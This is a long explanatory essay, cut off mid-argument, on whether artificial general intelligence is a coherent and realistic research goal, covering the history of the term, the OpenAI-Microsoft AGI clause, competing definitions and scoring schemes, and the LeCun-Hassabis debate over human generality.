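# Is general AI, able to do any human intellectual task, a realistic near-term research goal?

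## Strong AI, general AI and the questions behind the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, means a machine that can do any intellectual task that people can do. Researchers have argued since the 1950s over whether anyone could build one. Several of the world's largest technology companies now say they aim to do so, and some of their leaders say AGI has already arrived. Critics answer that the term has no settled meaning and cannot guide research. The dispute is about whether AGI is a research target, which is definite enough to plan towards and to recognise once achieved, or only a guiding ideal, which gives research a direction but no definite end.

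Part of the trouble is that newspapers and policy papers use "strong AI", "human-level AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, though the terms mean different things.

### Narrow, general, strong and super

Narrow AI handles one task or a small set of tasks. Chess programs are narrow, as is software that transcribes speech or predicts a protein's likely shape from its amino acids, two examples from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), linguist Emily Bender's critical history of the term. A general system can move from one field to another, including to jobs its makers never had in mind. AGI must also be about as good as people, but definitions differ on how good it must be and which people it is compared with.

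"Human-level AI" sets a standard of performance without specifying the tasks. Most people who use the phrase mean human-level at everything, which makes it a near-synonym of AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across intellectual tasks. The word recently acquired a second, official use in the United States, which does not indicate what the software can do. President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal agencies are now supposed to write "super intelligence" instead. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI" and notes that "superintelligence" ordinarily refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

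The term "strong AI" originally named a thesis rather than a kind of machine. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished two views, which he named weak AI and strong AI. Weak AI holds that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets psychologists state and test their theories precisely. Strong AI holds that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI but rejected strong AI.

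The meaning of "strong AI" has since changed. The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, told the United Nations that people sometimes use "weak AI" for narrow systems and "strong AI" for AGI, which leaves out Searle's question about minds. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on a Marine Corps University site, treats strong AI, AGI and superintelligence as synonyms.

The terms refer to three separate properties: how many kinds of task a system can do, how well it does them, and whether it has a mind. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Both examples come from Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article on how the meaning of AGI has slipped. Searle's adding machine can add but understands nothing, whereas a dog can neither add nor write a letter but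 has a mind, if Searle is right to credit animals with mental states.

The distinction between performance and mind matters most for what follows. In Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room, a person writes answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's but understands none of them. So even if Searle is right that strong AI is false, a machine without a mind could in principle do every intellectual task a person can, which would make it AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean either superintelligence or something like "does it have a soul or is it conscious?" Both are different from whether a machine can do any human intellectual task.

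### How the terms came about

The ambition to build general AI is older than the term "general AI". John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a two-month project at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. He and three co-authors conjectured in it that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender regards the new term as marketing from the start, meant to group diverse problems together and appeal to a funder. She also objects that by calling their premise a conjecture, the four avoided having to support it. That is a fair description of the proposal's logic, although a conjecture is also a normal way to start a research programme.

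Ambitious projects to build a thinking machine followed and failed, and some confident early predictions also proved wrong. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he still updates, recounts how the mainstream of the field turned from general-purpose systems to specific problems in the 1970s and 1980s. The narrower focus produced results, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving among the tasks on which researchers made much more progress than on human-like intelligence. The shift also made it harder for researchers to discuss general AI openly without losing respect. Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build general systems in the 1990s, told Musser that if you talked about real thinking machines "people thought you were a nutcase".

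The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" came from outside that circle. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote a paper on future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, and needed a term for machines that could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle in place of a person. His definition covered systems that roughly matched or exceeded the human brain in complexity and speed, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take over from people at almost any point in industry or war. He added that they did not have to be "conscious", which set aside the question of whether they had minds.

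Hardly anyone noticed, and a few years later a group of researchers coined the term again. The Chinese business and technology site Huxiu retells the episode in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) (roughly, "GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"). In 2001 Goertzel and others were planning a book about the field's original aim and could not agree on a title. They tried "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested on the mailing list that if they meant machines with general ability, they should put "general" in the name. The group settled on the term in 2002. Around 2005 Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used it first.

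Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the book, which came out in 2006. About 40 researchers met for a workshop that same year. Because mainstream AI did not share their outlook, the group founded its own conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Wang writes that many of them saw AGI as simply the original AI, with a G added to distinguish it from the narrow work that had come to be called AI. They agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole but not on a definition, and Wang says they still have not converged on a common objective.

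Companies then took up AGI as a goal. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis told a conference audience that he meant to build it, according to a profile reprinted by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. He and Legg founded DeepMind, which Google now owns. OpenAI followed in 2015. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard drawn from the labour market rather than from psychology.

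OpenAI then wrote the term into its contract with Microsoft, its main investor. If OpenAI's board had declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to any later technology. Huxiu reports that the contract did not define AGI. In 2023 the two companies added a second trigger, a profit of about $100 billion. In April 2026 they replaced the triggers with fixed dates. For several years, then, a great deal of money depended on a term that the companies had not clearly defined, which gives the critics' complaint some practical weight.

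### What the systems are, and what they can do

Most of the present argument concerns large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers adjust those numbers until the network predicts the next word in a passage of text well, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out instructions. To predict text well, the network has to pick up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, which is why the resulting model can be general. An agent is such a model inside a loop of ordinary software. The model receives a goal, chooses an action such as running a program or searching the web, receives the result, and chooses again until the job is finished. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

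The leading systems of December 2026 are models of this kind working as agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is a fair example. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who had early access, found that it could work on one complex job for days. In one demonstration it made a website in which visitors walk through the ancient Library of Alexandria, which required programming, historical research and design. In August an internal version solved ten open problems in mathematics, one of them open since 1999, and OpenAI published proofs that a computer can check step by step. In unfamiliar puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, the model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

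The model also has gaps. It invents a useful shorthand for such a game but does not keep it for later tasks. The longest job it can finish alone drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. All of these figures are in Huxiu's account, whose author thinks they fall short of AGI. Others think the same record amounts to AGI.

### Five questions in one

How can informed people look at the same machines and disagree so completely? Often because they are answering different questions. Wang lists four that every AGI researcher has to face: what AGI is, whether anyone can build it, how, and whether they should. The public dispute mostly skips the "how" and adds two questions about timing. Someone who asks whether AGI is "realistic" may therefore be asking any of these:

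- Is the goal coherent?
- Is it possible?
- Is it near?
- Has it been reached?
- Should research be organised around it?

The first question is whether general AI is a coherent goal, because the other questions are pointless if it isn't. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that it isn't. They say that AGI lacks a precise meaning and refers to no particular technology, and that its definitions shift to suit whoever is raising the money. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta says it is building AGI, has admitted to having no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Wang concedes much of this but draws a different conclusion. He writes that some AGI projects aim to copy the structure of the brain and others to match human behaviour or problem-solving, and that the best route to one aim is usually a poor route to another. On that view, the label is loose but the goals under it may be quite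 definite. The fact that people use the term in several ways does not show that every use is meaningless.

Searle, for example, thought strong AI was a coherent idea but an impossible one. He stated its thesis more clearly than most of its supporters had, then argued that no program could make it true. He accepted that machines can think, because brains are machines, but denied that running a program is enough. His argument concerns minds, so it leaves open whether a computer could do all the work that people do.

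Whether general AI is possible and whether it is near are just as easy to confuse. The common objections that Wang and Goertzel set out to answer in 2006 included "AGI is impossible" and "it is too early to work on AGI". Someone can raise the second objection without believing the first. Gubrud, for example, thought in 1997 that advanced AGI was possible but some way off, and that it might come within the first few decades of the next century. The two questions also call for different evidence. Arguments about whether AGI is near depend on trend lines, money and the record of past forecasts, while a trend line cannot settle whether it is possible, which is argued from philosophy and the theory of computation.

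People who say AGI is near and people who say it has been reached can differ by only a matter of months. About a week before Astra's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not quite at AGI but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that AGI was here, without giving a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already counted as AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says that even today's far stronger models do not count, since a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet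 first. Agüera y Arcas and Bach hardly disagree about what the models do, but they disagree about how much "general intelligence" requires, so the dispute over whether AGI has been reached depends on how it is defined.

Whether research should be organised around AGI is the question that depends least on the other four. Goertzel and his colleagues said yes when most of their field thought the goal remote or slightly mad. A person can also believe that AGI is coherent, possible and close, and still say no. They might object that AGI is dangerous or that general-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones, which are two more of the objections on Wang's list. The objection about danger would be stronger the nearer AGI is. The objection about special-purpose systems is about value for money, and a laboratory or ministry with a particular problem and a small budget could find it decisive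 without having an opinion on when AGI will come.

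## What "any human intellectual task" requires

Whether a machine can do "any human intellectual task" depends on how "any", "human" and "intellectual" are defined. "Any" can mean every task, most tasks or a fair sample of them. "Human" can mean a typical adult, a well-educated one, the best expert in each field or all the experts put together. "Intellectual" may or may not cover sight and hearing, a sense of other people's moods, and work that needs a body.

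### A receptionist as the test case

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, thought that ordinary jobs were a better test of machine intelligence than conversation. His lecture slides list candidates including receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The receptionist's job is a useful example because it looks simple but requires several kinds of ability.

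A receptionist at a doctor's surgery spends most of the day on appointments, phone calls and paperwork, and a morning's trial could show whether a machine can handle a sample of those tasks. "Most tasks" is a slightly harder standard, but a machine could meet it and still fail at the rest, such as helping a patient who collapses in the waiting room. Such emergencies are rare, but they are a good part of why the surgery wants somebody at the desk. "Every task" allows no exceptions, and no person could meet that standard either, since even a superb receptionist usually can't audit a bank. "Every task" therefore has to mean every task that some human can do, which compares the machine with all experts together, even if whoever set the standard didn't intend that.

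The threshold depends just as much on which human the AI is compared with. An adult picked at random to work as a receptionist would probably lose appointments and annoy people for a week. Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, since employers hire specialists. Beating the average working receptionist is harder, and beating the best one in the country is harder still.

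Published definitions use nearly all of these groups. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with one well-educated adult and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all such adults. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions, and one at the other extreme requires AGI to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. That is close to what other people call superintelligence.

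"Intellectual" is the least obvious of the three. Sorting out a booking by email is plainly intellectual work, but hearing that a caller is confused rather than rude takes perception and social judgement, and pushing a wheelchair takes a body. Hendrycks and colleagues include sight and hearing but leave out motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors.

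It is hard to say which parts of a task are intellectual. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete patterns of shapes. The leading models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the pictures. When the same problems were described in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Whether they could do the intellectual part of the test depends on whether that part includes looking at the pictures.

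Some proposed tests of general AI require a body. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two of them. In the coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever manage. In Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. Much of the difficulty in the coffee test is working out where a stranger keeps the cups, which is a kind of reasoning, so a definition that leaves out physical tasks also leaves out some of the reasoning they require.

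### Definitions based on paid work

The standard in OpenAI's charter, to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", settles each of these points. "Most" means that a machine could be bad at some jobs, such as receptionist, and still qualify. "Outperform" means that being as good as people isn't enough. "Economically valuable work" includes physical work, which makes up a great deal of paid work, so a literal reading requires capable robots. It excludes anything people do unpaid, however much thought it takes. Todd's practical version is that you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job.

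The charter also doesn't fix a date for the list of valuable work. Once machines do a task cheaply, it makes up a smaller share of paid human work, and more of what remains is work that machines do badly. The threshold therefore gets harder to reach as machines improve, unless the list is fixed as of 2018, when OpenAI published the charter.

Nilsson's employment test is older and in one way more useful, because researchers can use it to measure partial progress. To pass, a machine must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and progress is the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The human standard is also modest, since a machine has to do the receptionist's job acceptably, not better than everyone else. But the test is very broad, and it includes jobs such as cleaner and roofer's helper, so no system confined to a computer could pass it. MIRI calls the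 employment test more demanding than the robot student test.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's definition has had one serious practical test, in the company's contract with Microsoft. The 36-page agreement of 2019, which became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, defines AGI in almost exactly the words of OpenAI's charter, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). But that definition includes no way to check whether a given system qualifies. Until October 2025, as TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* explains, OpenAI alone could declare that AGI had been reached, even though a declaration would have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology.

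*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, explains that under the 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors were entitled to. This criterion is measurable but has little to do with generality. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone, a narrow technology, has also generated billions.

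In October 2025 the companies turned to a jury. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A good deal still depended on the verdict:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came sooner.

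Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, now ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI, so the companies' largest stake no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached.

Six months later the two companies dropped the rest of the clause. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the rate stays at 20% of revenue and interprets the quoted phrase as a reference to the old clause. Willison reads the phrase as ending the clause. Over seven years the companies tried a written definition, a sum of money, a panel and finally fixed dates, but they never published a way to measure "most economically valuable work".

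OpenAI has since talked about AGI more loosely. The principles Altman published the same month focus less on a future AGI and more on present problems than the 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In September a reporter asked Brockman whether his welcome to "the AGI era" was a formal declaration. He answered that the term no longer affected the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, Huxiu reports.

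### Levels, faculties and the speed of learning

To avoid a single threshold, Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and others at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI" in 2023, a grid that rates a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out the upper levels. A "competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one beats everybody. Below these are "emerging" AGI and no AI at all.

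Under this scheme, a machine rated "competent" at reception work would do better than about half of working receptionists, because the scheme compares machines with people who have the relevant skill. The grid also rates performance separately from generality. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was "virtuoso" but narrow, while the chatbots of 2024 were general but only "emerging". Todd reports that a 2025 update still rated the best systems "emerging".

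The grid's weak part is its generality scale, which has only two settings, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five degrees, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle complex tasks across several fields. In both this version and the original, "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required. Neither version lists the tasks. Todd accepts that any cut-off along the scale is arbitrary, but thinks the human level is the natural place for one.

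DeepMind's later work starts from abilities instead of tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They would test each faculty with several unpublished tasks and give people the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. A system would get a percentile for each faculty but no overall score.

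The 2023 grid compared machines with skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That lowers the standard for the receptionist's specialised work, but the profile raises it again. One of the paper's hypothetical systems scores above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do the same. They are related, so the true share is higher, but it must still be well under half.

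Burnell and colleagues find that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, all of which a receptionist needs. They don't score any real system in the paper.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, has a deeper objection to measuring people's jobs or exam results. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. In 2019 he proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, allowing for its prior knowledge and practice. On this view, how quickly the receptionist could take over the front desk of a hotel matters far more than how well they work after a year at the surgery.

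ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series and the source of the puzzle games that GPT-6 Astra played, puts part of this into practice. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, says that scoring completion alone would not show how efficiently the system had learned. But the count begins when the game begins, so it leaves out everything the model learned in training, which is a large omission by Chollet's definition. ARC Prize also cautions, as AGI Society notes, that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

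The main definitions therefore differ on all three words:

| Definition | "Any" | "Human" | "Intellectual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Not specified; the machine must do better | Paid work, with no exception for physical jobs |
| Nilsson's employment test | The jobs people ordinarily do for pay | An acceptable worker in each job | Includes physical jobs |
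| Levels of AGI, "competent" | Most of a wide range of tasks | The median skilled adult | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties | A representative sample of adults with secondary education | Includes perception and social cognition; movement is one form of output |
| Chollet | Unfamiliar tasks | In ARC-AGI-3, ordinary human testers | The ability to learn |
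| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities | One well-educated adult | Includes sight and hearing but not movement or touch |

### How the Hendrycks score works

Hendrycks and colleagues came closest to quantifying the requirement. The 33 people who signed the paper include neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large language models, and they rarely agree about AI. The paper starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups based on which test results tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists built it from about a century of test data, and most modern IQ tests follow it.

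The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each a weight of 10%. Each ability has narrower parts with their own shares of the ten points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, earned two, two, two, one and zero, which makes seven. The paper gives these full results for GPT-5 and for GPT-4, from 2023:

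| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
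| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what recent experience has taught | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A score of 100% counts as AGI under this definition. GPT-5 gained most of its 30 extra points in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and none in memory storage, accurate memory retrieval or speed.

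GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage even though chatbots can refer back to something a user wrote a minute earlier, because that counts as working memory. The storage questions test whether a system remembers things from previous days, such as the name of a person it met, the ending of a draft novel, or an accounting format the office agreed on that week. After training, a model's internal numbers don't change with use. A receptionist with GPT-5's profile would write excellent letters but remember no patients from previous days.

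The surgery could get round this by keeping a file of notes for the machine to read every day. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive to process and fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated detail. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the notes, because nobody uses the model alone. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software that supplies memory and tools. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the same AI receptionist can remember anything.

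Another, more basic objection to using human tests is that their designers assume the test-taker shares the basic features of human intelligence, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in a contribution for the OECD. A person who can solve calculus problems can almost certainly remember yesterday, so ordinary exams don't test for that. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing the simple abilities separately. But they acknowledge that the equal weights are their own choice, and the theory doesn't show that musical rhythm and voice quality together should count as much as induction.

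### What an average hides

Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A machine that scores 100% in nine abilities and zero in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90%, which would make it nearly AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero, the bottom of the scale, because one of the scores is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have crippling amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, but most people who quote the score give only the total.

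Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a single figure that penalises imbalance. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

M(*p*) = ((s₁^*p* + s₂^*p* + … + s₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even further. Fourati calculates M for every value of *p* from 1 down to −1 and averages the results. The starting figure for GPT-5 is an earlier total of 58%; the paper's current version gives 57%.

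| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Averaged over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The 16% in the middle of GPT-5's row is a geometric mean, which should be zero because GPT-5 has a zero among its scores. It is positive only because Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved it. The final 24% is less sensitive to this choice and would fall only to about 22% with a true zero.

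Even so, the 24% mostly reflects one gap, GPT-5's zero for memory storage. The machine with nine perfect abilities and one zero would score only about 38% on Fourati's scale. Fourati also calculates what happens if GPT-5's memory storage score rises from 0 to 30% and nothing else changes. The ordinary average rises from 58% to 61%, while the new measure more than doubles, to about 55%, so replacing no memory with a fairly poor one would look like a large advance towards AGI.

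Fourati argues for severity because abilities depend on one another. People reason with the help of working memory and learn with the help of long-term memory, so a missing part holds back the rest. This argument is persuasive for memory but much less so for hearing. A profoundly deaf professor could lose nearly all ten points for auditory processing, and a strict geometric mean would then put the professor's general intelligence at about zero. An ordinary average gives 90%, which is far closer to what most people would say. How much a gap matters depends on the ability and on the work, and neither formula accounts for that.

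As an outside check, Fourati compares GPT-5's 24% and 58% with its results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test in Chollet's series, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. The 24% is closer, but this is weak support because the percentages measure different things and have no common scale. A better point is that the ten scores are themselves averages. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes a zero for adapting to unstated rules, and a geometric mean with the paper's weights reduces it to 19%.

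Both figures describe a model from August 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no total for a 2026 model seems to have appeared elsewhere. Todd expected GPT-5.4, an early 2026 model, to do better than GPT-5 with suitable software around it, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every ability. Adam Khoja, one of the 33, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast, but didn't give their scores.

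## Whether general intelligence can be a research target

A goal that people can plan for usually meets four conditions. It has a test that shows when the work is finished. Separate teams can work on separate parts of it. Researchers get feedback along the way and can drop what isn't working. Someone is willing and able to fund it. A goal that fails one of these conditions can still serve as a guiding ideal.

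### The Moon, cancer and AGI

The Moon landing met all four conditions. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely by the end of the decade. Anyone with a television could check the result. The work split into rocket stages, a spacecraft, a lander and a guidance computer, which different contractors built. The Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 provided feedback, as astronauts practised docking in Earth orbit before anyone had to do it near the Moon. Congress paid about $25 billion for the programme.

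"Cure cancer" is a less definite goal. President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, but cancer is hundreds of diseases, and no single event would count as the cure. The goal is a guiding ideal that contains hundreds of research targets, and it meets the other conditions. Researchers can work on one cancer at a time, measure how long patients survive in trials, and get funding from governments, charities and drug companies. In the 1960s about one child in ten with the most common childhood leukaemia was alive five years after diagnosis, and now about nine in ten are. Researchers achieved this without having to define a cure for cancer in general.

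As a research goal, AGI is more like curing cancer than landing on the Moon. Companies are willing to pay for it, and benchmarks give plenty of feedback, though not on everything that matters. Researchers can also divide it into parts to some extent, such as the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score, and a laboratory can work on long-term memory without working on hearing. But much recent progress came from training one large network on a lot of data, which improves several abilities at once, so the parts are less separate than a rocket and a lander.

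The main difficulty is that published definitions of general intelligence set conflicting tests of success. For example, a machine could do most paid work and still learn too slowly to meet François Chollet's definition. General intelligence can therefore be a target, at least on paper, for a laboratory that commits to one written definition, but it remains an ideal for a field that commits only to "AGI".

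In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard and conclude that every popular definition of AGI fails it. They require a goal to be feasible in theory, internally consistent (if it claims to be general, it must really be general) and assessable, meaning it leads to clear subgoals and comes with a measure of progress. They consider the definition in OpenAI's charter unassessable because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it models generality on a well-educated adult, and they deny that people are general.

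### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

One of the paper's four authors is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both at length.

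LeCun argues that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised, so the phrase is a label for something that isn't general. He says we feel general only because we can't see what we are missing. For example, he says we "suck at" chess because playing it well means searching through an enormous number of possible moves, and our brains have neither the speed nor the memory for that.

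Goldfeder and colleagues take the example further. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since a programmer can now write, without much difficulty, software that beats him. Other animals can find their way by echo, which we do badly or not at all. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but chess has been easier than walking to build into machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. They argue that evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and that we then mistook those skills for intelligence itself.

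Hassabis answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean doing well at every possible problem, and Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He calls a system general if its design could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains meet this definition and today's large AI models approximately do. He also found it remarkable that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

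Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good answer to Hassabis's definition, which is very easy to satisfy. A slow, simple learning program could also learn a great deal with unlimited memory and a billion years, but few people would call it intelligent.

But LeCun's standard is too strict to be useful, because nothing could meet it. We call a doctor a general practitioner even though no doctor treats every illness in every species. "Any human intellectual task" refers to the range of things that people do or can learn to do. That range may be a small and peculiar part of all possible problems, as LeCun says, but a machine that covered it would still be able to do any human intellectual task. His argument is a reason to dislike the name "AGI", but it doesn't show that researchers have nothing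 to aim at.

The paper anticipates this reply and argues that words matter when a whole field takes its goal from them. If researchers believe that people are the model of generality, they may try to imitate people, which rules out a lot of useful work that no person can do. The paper instead proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also gain skills they lack. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly the system learns a new task.

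Learning speed is easier to measure than the ability to do "everything", but somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide which are important. A receptionist, a surgeon and a defence ministry would list different tasks. Defining success is therefore much the same problem for the new goal as for the old one.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a mathematical argument based on the no-free-lunch theorems. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved that no learning method beats any other when you average over all possible problems. People often cite these theorems as proof that general-purpose learning is impossible.

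To see how the proof works, suppose that a program sees four emails, each marked "spam" or "genuine", and has to mark a fifth. Of all the possible ways to mark five emails, exactly two agree with the four marks it has seen, one in which the fifth email is spam and one in which it is genuine. If both are equally likely, the program will be right half the time whatever it guesses, so studying the four emails carefully works no better than tossing a coin or deliberately going against the evidence.

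The same reasoning works for any number of examples and labels. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version for problems in which a program has to sort things into *n* categories:

average share of errors on new examples = (*n* − 1) / *n*

Every method gets half of the new examples wrong when there are two categories and nine in ten wrong when there are ten, as with handwritten digits. These are the error rates you would expect from guessing.

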